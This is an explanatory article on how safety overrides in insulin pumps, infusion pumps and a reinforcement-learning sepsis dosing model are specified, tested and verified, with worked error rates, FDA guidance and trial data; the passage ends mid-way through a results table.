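# Verifying safety overrides in learned clinical and decision-support systems

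## What a safety override is and what it takes to verify one

A safety override is a function that blocks, replaces or escalates a system's action to prevent harm. Infusion pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines contain them, as does some software that advises clinicians on treatment. In older devices, an engineer wrote the override as a rule that another engineer could read. Many newer systems include learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from written rules. The override, or the judgement that triggers it, may be one of these components. If either is learned, it is much harder to show that the override will work when a patient needs it.

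For example, a person with type 1 diabetes may wear a glucose sensor and a pump that infuses insulin to lower blood glucose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, and several hours of it can cause a seizure. The simplest override stops the pump when glucose falls too low. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this "threshold suspend" in its *Types of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems* and describes it as a possible back-up for a patient who cannot respond to low glucose.

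Such an override has a trigger, a decision and an action. The trigger is the measured or inferred condition that makes the override act, in this case a sensor reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a common threshold for low glucose. The decision is whether to stop the insulin, for how long, and whether to sound an alarm first. The action is the physical result, in this case that the pump stops delivering insulin. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a guidance on devices that adjust treatment from a patient's own measurements, divides these devices in nearly the same way, into sensor, control algorithm and actuator. Each part can fail while the others work. The sensor can read 85 mg/dL when blood glucose is 60, the decision rule can restart the insulin too early, or a dropped radio link can keep the stop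 command from reaching the pump.

### Where learning can enter

In the simplest arrangement, a written rule limits a learned controller. For example, a neural network chooses the insulin dose, and a few lines of ordinary code cut the dose to zero when measured glucose is below the threshold. An engineer can check those lines without understanding the network. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reprinted in India as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), describes this design as a supervision function. It warns that simple limits can restrict a learned controller so much that it merely mimics the limiter, leaving no reason to use the controller. It also warns that limiting only the present output is not enough when the controlled system responds slowly. Insulin infused an hour ago keeps lowering glucose after the pump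 stops, so the rule has to account for insulin the body has not yet used.

A designer can instead write the rule by hand but use a learned model to trigger it. For example, the code might stop the pump if a model fitted to past patients predicts that glucose will be below 70 in half an hour. Acting on a forecast is useful because, as *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* points out, stopping the pump at the threshold makes an episode of low glucose less severe but does not prevent it. Commercial systems already act on forecasts. The FDA's February 2026 clearance letter for Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose Technology, in the copy hosted by Innolitics, covers suspension on measured or predicted low glucose. A forecast can also come from a fixed formula, in which case nothing in the override is learned. When the forecast is learned, an engineer can still prove that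 the pump stops whenever the forecast is low, but cannot tell from the rule whether the forecast is right.

Finally, an override may exist only as trained behaviour, with no explicit rule. Examples are a language model that declines to recommend a lethal dose and a dosing controller whose training penalised dangerous doses. The trigger, decision and action all depend on the same fitted parameters, so nobody can isolate the override to test it. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, each identified risk in conventional safety software has its own mitigation, and engineers usually keep the mitigations from interfering with one another so that they can check them one at a time. When the mitigation is a batch of training examples, its influence on the finished model is uncertain, and examples added later to address a different risk can interfere with it.

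The same text grades learned components by how close they are to the safety function. At level A1, the component can make automated decisions within the safety-related system. At level D, it has no part in the safety function and, because of strict separation, no effect on it. Learned triggers and trained-in overrides belong at or near A1. A learned controller inside a written rule fits level C better than D. For example, an insulin controller that doses badly will push glucose low more often and so trigger the override more often, and the text's example of level C is such a change in the demand rate on a safety system. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a clearer case of level D, in which the AI only informs human operators and an independent, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown.

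For a long time, safety engineers mostly kept learned components out of their systems. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) cites two tables in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, that do not recommend AI above the lowest of four Safety Integrity Levels. The reasons include less predictable behaviour and a design that is harder to verify and test. Nothing has yet replaced that guidance. In October 2026 the hydrogen paper could cite only guidelines and a technical specification still in development, and the FDA's 2023 guidance says it makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and refers manufacturers to the agency for discussion. Anyone assessing a learned override therefore has to weigh the evidence for that particular system, with little agreement on what evidence is sufficient.

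### Two error rates

An occasion on which the hazard is present and the override ought to act is a demand. An override can go wrong by failing on a demand or by acting when there is none, and each error has its own rate:

- failure on demand = P(harmful action not prevented | hazard present)
- rate of needless activation = P(override acts | no hazard present)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each rate is calculated over a different group of occasions, and in most clinical settings the group without a hazard is far larger.

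Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions, of which 1% are hazardous. Suppose also that its override misses 5% of the hazardous decisions, acts needlessly on 2% of the rest, and prevents the harm whenever it acts on a hazardous one.

| | Override acts | Override does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| No hazard | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

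There are 500 misses and 19,800 needless activations, and only 9,500 of the 29,300 activations, about 32%, are warranted. In general, if *p* is the share of decisions that are hazardous, *f* the failure on demand and *n* the rate of needless activation, the warranted share is

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*n*].

Better detection would barely raise the share of activations that are warranted. Even if the override caught every hazard, that share would be only 34%, whereas halving the needless rate to 1% would raise it to 49%. If the same override moved to a ward where 0.1% of decisions were hazardous, the share would fall below 5%. Staff who find that nineteen in twenty activations are pointless have a good reason to switch the override off, so the needless rate also affects safety.

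Real triggers show the same pattern. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, compared a Korean glucose sensor with a laboratory analyser in 83 adults and collected 10,029 usable pairs of readings. The analyser found glucose below 70 mg/dL in 169 of them. The sensor would have raised an alert within 15 minutes for 111 of those, so it missed 34%. The analyser confirmed 92 of the sensor's 167 low-glucose alerts, or 55%. Nearly half the alerts were therefore wrong, even though the 75 unconfirmed alerts equal only about 0.8% of the roughly 9,860 readings that were not low.

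A miss rate for a sensor is also a floor for the whole override. Preventing the harm takes a trigger that fires, a correct decision and an action that works, and the probabilities multiply:

P(prevented | hazard) = P(trigger fires | hazard) × P(right decision | trigger fires, hazard) × P(action works | right decision, trigger fires, hazard).

Because no factor can exceed one, a pump that relied on this sensor and this alert line alone would fail on at least 34% of demands, the sensor's own failure rate, even with perfect software and a perfect motor. That would be an unfair use of this product, which the Korean regulator approved only as an adjunct, but the same reasoning applies to any sensor.

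The rarest demands usually matter most, and we have the least evidence about them. Only 17 of the readings that Kim and colleagues collected were below 54 mg/dL, and the sensor detected 7 of them within 15 minutes. Even if the readings were independent, this result would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 18% to 67%, and repeated readings from the same patient are not independent. The investigators did not lower anyone's glucose on purpose, which made the study safer but meant that it produced less evidence about dangerous lows.

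Published figures are easy to misread because the same term can refer to rates with different denominators. In *A Prospective Multicenter Evaluation of the Accuracy*, a study of an implanted glucose sensor, the "false alert rate" is the share of alerts that the reference measurement did not confirm. This equals one minus the warranted share, and it changes with how common low glucose is among the patients. Figures also depend on the alert threshold. *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety* reports 88.8% alert accuracy for low glucose on the Yuwell CT3 sensor, but with the threshold at 80 mg/dL. This does not show that the CT3 would do better than the Korean sensor at 70 mg/dL.

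Predictive overrides are harder to verify because a successful one prevents the event that would have shown it was needed. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* describes 52 suspensions in ten people who took no extra carbohydrate, and none of the 52 was associated with hypoglycaemia. The pump may have prevented a low each time, or many of those lows might never have happened anyway. The glucose record alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so estimating the rate of needless suspensions requires either comparing the same override switched on and off or relying on a simulation.

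### Verification, validation and the case for safety

In the FDA's guidance, verification shows that a device meets its specification, and validation shows that the specified design meets users' needs and the intended use. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" differently, for a check during training on whether the model has converged. In one of the guidance's examples, a clinical study might adjust an infusion once an hour from a fixed decision table, and a manufacturer might then build a controller that applies the same table more often. The software could pass verification by reproducing the table perfectly, but validation would still have to show that the table is safe at the faster pace, because the original study tested only hourly adjustments.

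Formal verification, the strongest kind of verification, is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range. For the insulin override, the property might be that the command to the pump is zero whenever the sensor reads from 40 to 69 mg/dL, whatever dose the controller proposes. Testing checks only a sample of these cases. Because the property is defined by sensor readings rather than actual blood glucose, the pump can keep delivering insulin without violating it when blood glucose is 60 mg/dL but the sensor reads 85.

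The specification usually comes from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could contribute to harm, which engineers use to derive safety requirements. The FDA asks manufacturers to look for causes in the patient, the device and the use, such as a meal or second drug that changes the patient's response, a sensor that drifts, or a nurse who watches less closely because the machine has been reliable. If the analysis misses a hazard, engineers won't write a requirement for it, and later verification won't reveal the gap.

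Learned components weaken the first link in this chain. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the choice of training data replaces a formal specification of behaviour, so there may be no individual requirement to trace a given behaviour back to. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argue in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that developers and clinicians only partly understand what they want a clinical AI system to do, so no concrete specification can fully capture it. If they are right, a learned override can never be fully validated, however well it is verified.

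The other persistent problem is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. A new sensor model, a change of season or a different patient can cause it. Kim and colleagues excluded children, pregnant women and people with a recent history of severe hypoglycaemia. Those exclusions are reasonable in a trial, but the last group includes the people who could gain most from a pump that stops itself, and the measured error rates may not hold for them.

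Developers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Habli and colleagues value safety cases because they make hidden assumptions explicit, but object that most are static. Clinical practice changes, sometimes because of the AI system itself, so the premises of an argument that was sound at launch can become false without anyone revising it.

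Verifying any override requires answering four questions: what its makers specified, which inputs the claim covers, what evidence supports it, and what assumptions that evidence depends on. For a written low-glucose rule, the first two answers are short: the system gives no insulin while the reading is under 70, and this holds for every reading the sensor can produce. The evidence is a proof or a test of the code, plus clinical data on the sensor.

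One FDA criterion for sensors that feed automated insulin systems, which Innolitics lists for the Dexcom G6, is that more than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL lie within 15 mg/dL of the reference value. The G6 met it narrowly, with 88.5% and a lower confidence bound of 85.4%. But this criterion measures how accurate low readings are, whereas failure on demand depends on how often the sensor gives a low reading when blood glucose is actually low. A sensor could therefore meet the criterion and still miss many lows, so other tests have to cover those misses. The remaining assumptions are that the sensor stays attached, the pump carries out the command, and an hour or two without insulin does the patient no serious harm.

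## How a rule-based override is assured in infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs, nutrients and other fluids into the body at a programmed rate. Their overrides are written rules, such as an alarm for air in the tubing or a limit on the dose a nurse can enter. The pumps had a poor safety record in the 2000s, even though such rules should be fairly easy to verify. According to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 through 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen of those were Class I, the category in which serious harm or death is reasonably probable. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) counts more than 500 deaths among the reported events.

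These counts are not failure rates, because a report does not establish that the pump caused the harm, and nobody counted the infusions that went well on the roughly two million external pumps in US healthcare. The FDA found the same kinds of fault across manufacturers and pump types, and concluded that many came from poor design and engineering. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when there was a problem, and others gave false alarms. One software defect, called "key bounce", occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could program 100.

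Until then the agency had mostly dealt with faults one at a time. In April 2010 it published draft guidance that asked manufacturers for a safety case, and in December 2014 it issued the final version. It had first planned to turn the draft into a binding regulation, but the final document, the FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), only makes recommendations, and the agency's Federal Register notice describes safety cases as one method of making pumps safer. Manufacturers still have a strong reason to comply. Most of these pumps reach the US market through a 510(k), an application arguing that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA expects most new or modified pumps to differ technically from their predecessors, and it recommends the safety case as the way to show that the differences do no harm.

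There is little evidence that safety cases helped. The FDA ran a pilot with 30 applications between April 2010 and August 2012, and its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* summarises the results. Manufacturers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, but the FDA cleared more pumps, manufacturers withdrew fewer applications, and review times did not change significantly. These results describe the review process and do not include injuries. The FDA also began inspecting all 20 registered manufacturers in November 2011, so any later fall in injuries would be hard to attribute to safety cases alone.

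### A safety case for one rule

A safety case, as the FDA describes it, has three elements. A claim is a statement about a property of the system. Evidence is the information that supports the claim, such as test data, analysis or expert opinion. The argument explains why that evidence is enough. A large claim usually splits into smaller ones, each narrow enough for a particular test or study to support.

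Take a simple version of the low-glucose override, with illustrative numbers:

- If the sensor reading is below 70 mg/dL and the pump has been suspended for less than 120 minutes, command zero insulin.
- Otherwise, command the programmed dose.

A real pump also needs a rule for resetting the timer. The top claim might be that the pump adequately controls the risk of infusing insulin during low glucose in adults with type 1 diabetes who use it at home with a specified sensor. The claim should specify the patients, setting and sensor because the evidence may not hold for others.

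The trace starts from a hazard on the FDA's list for pumps, "infusion delivery error", which covers giving too much of the right drug. Here that means delivering insulin while glucose is low. Engineers derive a requirement from it: when a valid reading is below 70, the pump must command zero insulin within one minute, for up to 120 minutes, and sound an alarm. A programmer implements the requirement in a few lines of code and labels them with its number. Because programmers often get boundaries wrong, testers try readings of 69, 70 and 71 at 119 and 120 minutes. They also measure the fluid leaving the pump to confirm that the motor responds correctly to the command. If the test at 69 fails, engineers can use the label to find the lines that implement the requirement.

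An override can also cause harm. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider four ways this can happen, and each adds a requirement to the low-glucose rule.

| Way the override can go wrong | Requirement | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not act | A reading below 70 stops insulin | Boundary tests, bench test of the motor | The sensor reads high while glucose is low |
| Its action is unsafe | The user can see the suspension and cancel it | Tests with representative users | The sensor reads low while glucose is high, and the user is asleep |
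| It acts too early or too late | Insulin stops within one minute of the reading | Timing tests under heavy processor load | Insulin already in the body keeps lowering glucose |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Insulin resumes after 120 minutes | Timer tests, including a restart and a clock change | Glucose is still low when insulin resumes |

The FDA accepts deterministic, probabilistic and qualitative arguments, and even this small rule needs all three. The argument about the code is deterministic because a given reading always produces the same command. The argument about the sensor must be probabilistic. The choice of 70 as the threshold is partly a clinical judgement, so it also needs a qualitative argument. For any algorithm that recommends a dose, the FDA wants the formula in symbols, a list of the parameters users can change, and clinical data or another justification for its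 use in the intended patients.

Known software faults may remain at release and count toward the residual risk. For each one, the FDA asks for its symptoms, its location in the code, a description of the fix, a search for similar mistakes elsewhere, and an explanation of why it could not hurt anyone. The agency also recommends a separate argument, sometimes called a confidence case, that the hazard analysis is complete. Completeness is the hardest claim to support because later tests won't expose a missing hazard. The manufacturer also has an interest in the conclusion of the case it writes, so FDA reviewers compare its argument with reports from pumps already in use.

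### Whether the rule helps patients

Tests of the code cannot show that patients do better when the pump stops insulin. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) compared the same treatment with and without the override. The trial randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes, all with documented low glucose at night, to one of the two treatments for three months. Everyone wore a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. In one group, the pump also stopped insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell to a preset value.

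| | With override | Without override |
|---|---|---|
| People | 121 | 126 |
| Low-glucose events at night, per person per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Mean size of those events, mg/dL × minutes | 980 | 1,568 |
| People with a severe hypoglycaemic event | 0 | 4 |

The size of an event combines its depth and duration. Glucose that is 20 mg/dL too low for 49 minutes gives 980, and the same depth for about 78 minutes gives 1,568. The override made events 32% less frequent and about 37% smaller. Some events still occurred, as one would expect of a rule that acts only once glucose is already low.

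Stopping insulin could also do harm by letting glucose climb. The main safety measure was glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure of average glucose over the previous two to three months. It changed by similar amounts in both groups. No one developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids that can follow a long period without insulin. After 1,438 night-time suspensions that ran the full two hours, the mean sensor reading was 92.6 mg/dL. The standard deviation was 40.7 mg/dL, so some people were probably still low when the insulin resumed.

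This is good evidence that the rule helps, with some limits. The investigators measured night-time events with a glucose sensor, the same kind of instrument that triggered the override. When a sensor misses a low, the pump keeps running and the trial records no event. The comparison between groups is still fair because both wore sensors, but we cannot determine from the trial how many lows the override missed. Detecting severe hypoglycaemia does not depend on the sensor in this way, but four cases are too few for a firm conclusion. If the override had no effect, all four would still fall in the control group about 7% of the time. Medtronic MiniMed, which made the pumps, funded the trial, and three of the paper's ten named authors worked for Medtronic. All the participants had a history of night-time lows, so people with fewer lows would probably benefit less.

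### Fallback modes and closed-loop testing

A pump that only suspends insulin can leave every other decision to its user, but a closed-loop device keeps adjusting treatment by itself, so someone has to decide in advance what it should do when it can no longer do that safely. The FDA's 2023 guidance on these devices uses the term "fallback mode" for the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating automatically. In one of the agency's examples, a device whose sensor becomes disconnected notifies the user and continues delivering the drug at a preset rate.

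Neither obvious fallback for an insulin pump is entirely safe. Continuing at a preset rate removes the protection against low glucose. Stopping the pump would be fail-closed, meaning it treats an uncertain case as if the hazard were present, but many hours without insulin can cause ketoacidosis. A fallback also helps only with faults the device can detect, such as a disconnected sensor, and not with a plausible but wrong reading.

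Many fallback modes hand control to a person. The FDA asks manufacturers to allow for that person's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and to verify that users can perform the task. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Otherwise a limit on total insulin could be off by the amount of a manual injection. Automation can also hide a patient's decline. A device that keeps blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug may prevent an alarm that would have alerted a nurse.

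The FDA asks manufacturers to test under normal conditions and the worst conditions they can foresee, across the range of patients and settings, with disturbances such as a noisy sensor, a failed pump motor or a change in another drug. Testing all of these on people or animals may be impossible, so the agency also accepts evidence from simulation. Entirely virtual testing simulates both the patient and the whole device. Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the real device on a simulated patient, which can reveal delays and mechanical limits that a virtual test would miss.

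Both methods depend on the simulated patient. The FDA recommends comparing the patient model's predictions with experimental or clinical data that were not used to build the model. It also expects that manufacturers will generally design the controller with one patient model and test it with a different, often more detailed one. If engineers tuned an insulin controller on a model that underestimates the effect of a large meal, a test on the same model would repeat the mistake and the controller would pass.

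### What a proof about the code covers

For a rule as small as the low-glucose override, engineers can go beyond testing and prove that the code is correct. They first write the requirement as a contract:

for every reading *r*, suspension time *t* and programmed dose *d*: if *r* < 70 and *t* < 120, then command(*r*, *t*, *d*) = 0.

A tool translates the code and the contract into logical statements, which a prover tries to show are true for all permitted values. If one is false, the tool can often produce a counterexample. Suppose an engineer wrote the simpler contract "the command is zero whenever the reading is below 70". The proof would fail, with a counterexample such as a reading of 65 after 120 minutes, when the time limit restarts the insulin. The engineer would then have to decide whether the code or the contract is wrong. That is a medical question, and it is much better to find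 it before patients use the pump.

*The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how formal methods such as static analysis and model checking could fit into the development of artificial organs and other software-driven devices. Static analysis examines code without running it and, in its strictest form, proves that the program can never divide by zero or read outside an array. Model checking explores the order in which events can happen, which matters when a pump handles an alarm, a button press and a new sensor reading at nearly the same moment. Formal methods have long been used outside medicine. On Line 14 of the Paris Métro, the developers replaced unit testing with proof, and they report no faults since the line opened in October 1998. On NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis found five timing faults in the control software before launch, but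 faults of the same kind later interrupted the probe's operations in flight.

Some of the paper's contributors work for verification companies, and in places it overstates what verification can do, as when it describes formal verification as "leaving nothing to chance". Mehak Makhija, a quality specialist at Baxter Healthcare who wrote one of its sections, is more careful and calls a proof "only as meaningful as the requirements and model" behind it. If 70 mg/dL is the wrong threshold for a patient, the proof guarantees that the pump will apply the wrong threshold every time. A proof also applies only to the range of inputs it covers. Many countries measure glucose in millimoles per litre, in which 70 mg/dL is about 3.9. If a sensor sent readings in those units, the pump would treat a normal value of 6 as far below 70 and suspend insulin. A proof that covered readings from 40 to 400 would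 still be valid, but it would not apply to a reading of 6.

A proof also cannot improve the sensor. The sensor that Kim and colleagues studied detected 66% of lows. If the software failed on 1% of those, correcting it would reduce the failure on demand only from 34.7% (1 − 0.66 × 0.99) to 34%. The proof is still worth having, because a software fault can affect every pump of the same model at once, but for this override a better sensor would prevent far more harm.

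The main objection to proofs of ordinary code used to be the years of expert effort they took, but that objection is weakening quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude, in a project with the formal-methods company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), which is more than any person could review. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that human review is unnecessary because a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, even if the AI that wrote it makes mistakes.

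The proofs for the "123 verified libraries" cover only 239 small test programs built on those libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that those programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A similar proof for a pump would rule out some serious faults, but it would not show that the pump stops at 70.

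Verifying an override requires someone to write down what the pump should do. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used AI to prove that production cryptographic code is correct, and they could take their mathematical targets from existing libraries of specifications. Pump makers have less to draw on, although the FDA helped outside researchers develop an open-source safety model and reference specifications in its Generic Infusion Pump project. None of the AI-written proofs concerned a medical device, but a pump's control code is ordinary software too, and I see no reason the same methods should not work on it. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the effort will go into choosing the right requirements.

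### What the pump case depends on

This works because the rule is readable. A doctor who cannot program can see the number 70 and object to it, and the engineer can change it without affecting anything else. The rule also has few inputs. If the sensor reports whole numbers from 40 to 400, the timer counts minutes from 0 to 120, and the pump has 501 dose settings, there are about 22 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could check every one. A learned model that forecasts glucose from the last twelve readings has 361¹² possible inputs, or about 5 × 10³⁰, so covering them all requires a different kind of proof.

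Each line of code can also be traced to a requirement, and each requirement to a hazard. Finally, the rule stays the same until the manufacturer changes it. The FDA expects most changes to a pump to need a new application. Malhotra and colleagues note that after a change, engineers have to redo only the proofs that it breaks. Parts from other companies are harder to control, because a supplier can alter a sensor without touching the pump's code. The FDA therefore asks makers of closed-loop devices to have a process for noticing such changes and checking whether the device still meets its specification.

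A learned override can lack any of these features. If its designers replace the rule with a penalty during training, the doctor has no number 70 to question, and an engineer cannot trace a failure to a line of code.

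## An override taught by penalties in the AI Clinician for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It often lowers blood pressure, which intensive-care doctors raise with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, in which fluids alone cannot restore blood pressure, die in hospital, according to Habli and colleagues. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but too much can also injure them, and doctors still disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give.

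The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes how it was built from hospital records. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues tried to teach it to avoid four kinds of dangerous dose. A pump maker would have written a rule to block those doses, but Festor and colleagues penalised the model for each kind during training, so the override exists only as a change in how the model ranks doses.

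### How the model learned its doses

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, and the resulting set of choices is its policy. Such programs usually learn by trial and error, which would be dangerous with patients, so Komorowski and colleagues used records of what doctors had done during 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. They cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar cases, called states. The possible actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The only reward came at the end, and was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

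For each state *s* and dose *a*, the program estimates a value:

Q(*s*, *a*) = the expected sum of rewards if the patient gets dose *a* now and the policy chooses every later dose.

The AI Clinician recommends the dose with the highest value. If we ignore the 1% discount on rewards for each step of delay, we can convert values directly into chances of survival. A patient who survives with probability *p* has an expected reward of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. An 80% chance of survival therefore has a value of 60, and each extra percentage point adds 2.

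The 2018 model already had one hard limit. Komorowski and colleagues left out any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the training data, so the model could choose only doses that doctors had given fairly often in similar cases. This limit prevents the model from recommending untried treatments, but it does not exclude mistakes that doctors make often.

### A safety case for a learned component

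Festor and colleagues followed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method that guides developers through building a safety case for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, and a failure at any stage can send developers back to an earlier one. Medicine needs a method like this because regulators designed their frameworks for software that mostly follows written rules, as Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) point out in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*.

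| Stage | What AMLAS asks developers to do | What Festor and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Find the hazards the learned part could contribute to, and give it safety requirements | Considered too much and too little of each treatment |
| 2. Requirements | Turn those into requirements that they can measure on the model | Wrote four scenarios with numerical thresholds |
| 3. Data | Check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep some aside for verification | Relied on the 2018 account of the data |
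| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, record the design choices and test the results | Retrained the model with a penalty |
| 5. Verification | Check each requirement independently, on data the developers have not seen | Counted unsafe choices in the training data |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model inside the whole system and monitor it in use | Left this for later work |

The second stage requires expressing a clinical concern as a number, as with the pump's low-glucose rule. Hawkins and colleagues warn that vague requirements are a particular problem for rare events, such as safety incidents.

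NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts the method to hospitals. It asks developers to involve clinicians in describing the care pathway, writing the requirements, judging the data and testing the finished system. It also warns that a model with high overall accuracy can still fail on rare conditions. Developers should set a requirement for how the model handles distribution shift and agree with the hospital on who will watch for it, because the manufacturer will not always be on site.

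AMLAS does not fit the AI Clinician perfectly because it focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which each training example comes with a right answer, and nobody knows the right dose for a given patient at a given hour. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to judge sequences of actions. They tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle that lost 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting an obstacle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of trials and spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. It met both requirements in 500 random trials, reaching its goal in 60.8% of them and averaging 15.5 unsafe steps. When the verification team started it close to the obstacle, it failed both, with 57.6% and 23.5 steps. An average over ordinary cases can hide what a penalised model does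 in dangerous ones, so the AI Clinician needs a separate count for patients who are in danger.

### Four dangerous doses

Festor and colleagues had no agreed standard of sepsis care and no simulator good enough to explore unsafe doses without risk, so they relied on the medical literature and on expert clinicians, who refined the scenarios over several rounds. The thresholds use two pressures, both in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

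| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe dose | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians chose the unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
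| D | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Doctors made the "unsafe" choice in more than half of the cases in scenario A. Some of these choices were probably mistakes, but Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to have fewer failing organs and lower lactate, a sign of less stress on the body. Their doctors may have decided to tolerate low blood pressure. Other untreated patients may have been dying and no longer receiving active treatment, since the attempt to exclude such patients was imperfect. In scenario B, a patient with bleeding around the brain may need to be kept at an unusually high blood pressure.

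An earlier study, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), started from the hospital's workflow instead of the two treatments. It used a different model, a neural network that recommends the same treatments. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through each step from screening the patient to giving the drug, asking what would happen if something were missing, unwanted, late or incorrect. They found six hazards for vasopressors and analysed one in detail, a sudden change between consecutive doses, which can send blood pressure sharply up or down. Only five of its 19 possible causes, which included a kinked line, a nurse's arithmetic error and a badly chosen reward, concerned the design and training of the model.

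The team then tested for the hazard in records from 2,160 patients. Clinicians had made a dose jump of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min for 3% of the patients, while the model recommended one for 35%. Jia and colleagues gave the model the change from the previous dose as an extra input and included a penalty for large jumps in the error that training minimises. The model's share fell to 8%.

They concluded that the new model met the requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". But the requirement did not define how close, and the model's rate of 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The threshold of 0.75 also excludes some large changes. The model has five vasopressor levels, with medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a move between the lowest and the highest exceeds the threshold. An increase from 0.04 to 0.786 does not count as sudden because the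 difference is 0.746, even though the dose rises almost twentyfold.

Neither study covers the other's hazard. Festor and colleagues' four scenarios test one dose at a time, so a model could pass them all and still recommend doses that swing between extremes. Festor and colleagues also name hazards they left out, such as giving a large volume of fluid to a patient with heart failure.

### What the penalty changed

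Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician by subtracting 30 points whenever a recorded decision matched one of the four scenarios, then having the algorithm learn new values from the records. They found the figure by trial and error and report that it was large enough to alter the policy. The table gives their counts over all 984,269 decision points. Its last column divides each count by the number of decision points at which a patient was in one of the dangerous conditions.

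| | Unsafe choices | Share of all decision points | Share of dangerous points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 13.7% |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.9% | 12.0% |

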